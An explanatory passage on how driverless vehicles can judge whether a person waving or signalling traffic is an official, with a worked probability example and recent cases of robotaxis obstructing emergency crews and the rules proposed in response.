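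A vehicle therefore has to work out who is signalling as well as what they mean. The treaty helps a little by requiring officials directing traffic to be easy to identify from a distance, by day and night. But road workers and cyclists also wear bright vests, so a vest alone doesn't identify an official.

Suppose somebody is waving cars through a red light, and the vehicle estimates a 30% chance that this person is an officer. If 95% of officers and 10% of other people who do this wear a bright vest, seeing one raises the chance to 80%. Suppose a patrol car with flashing lights also stands beside 80% of officers and 5% of the others. If the two cues are independent, seeing both raises the chance to about 98%. If the vehicle may accept at most a 2% chance of being wrong, as in the earlier example of the officer at a junction, both cues are needed to meet that limit, and they do so only narrowly.

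Authority matters much less for "stop". A bystander with a raised palm may have seen a child or a fallen cable that the vehicle can't detect, and if there is nothing there, stopping usually delays the vehicle by only a few seconds. It would be sensible for the vehicle to stop for almost anyone, but to drive through a red light only when an official directs it to. But a prankster could then hold up a driverless car by raising a hand, so the vehicle also needs a way to decide when it can drive on.

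Asking a person to check can take too long. During a fatal gas explosion in Dallas in 2026, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for over three minutes, partly because a remote worker asked an officer for identification. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), the source for this account, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so some details may be inaccurate.

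Authorities can avoid part of the problem by contacting the company directly. California planned rules for July 2026 that would give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency workers and let officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to AI Directory. Austin already expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergencies, but on the night of the shooting the closed area was much smaller. These arrangements do little to help a road worker or a school crossing guard, who usually has only a sign or a raised hand to stop a car.
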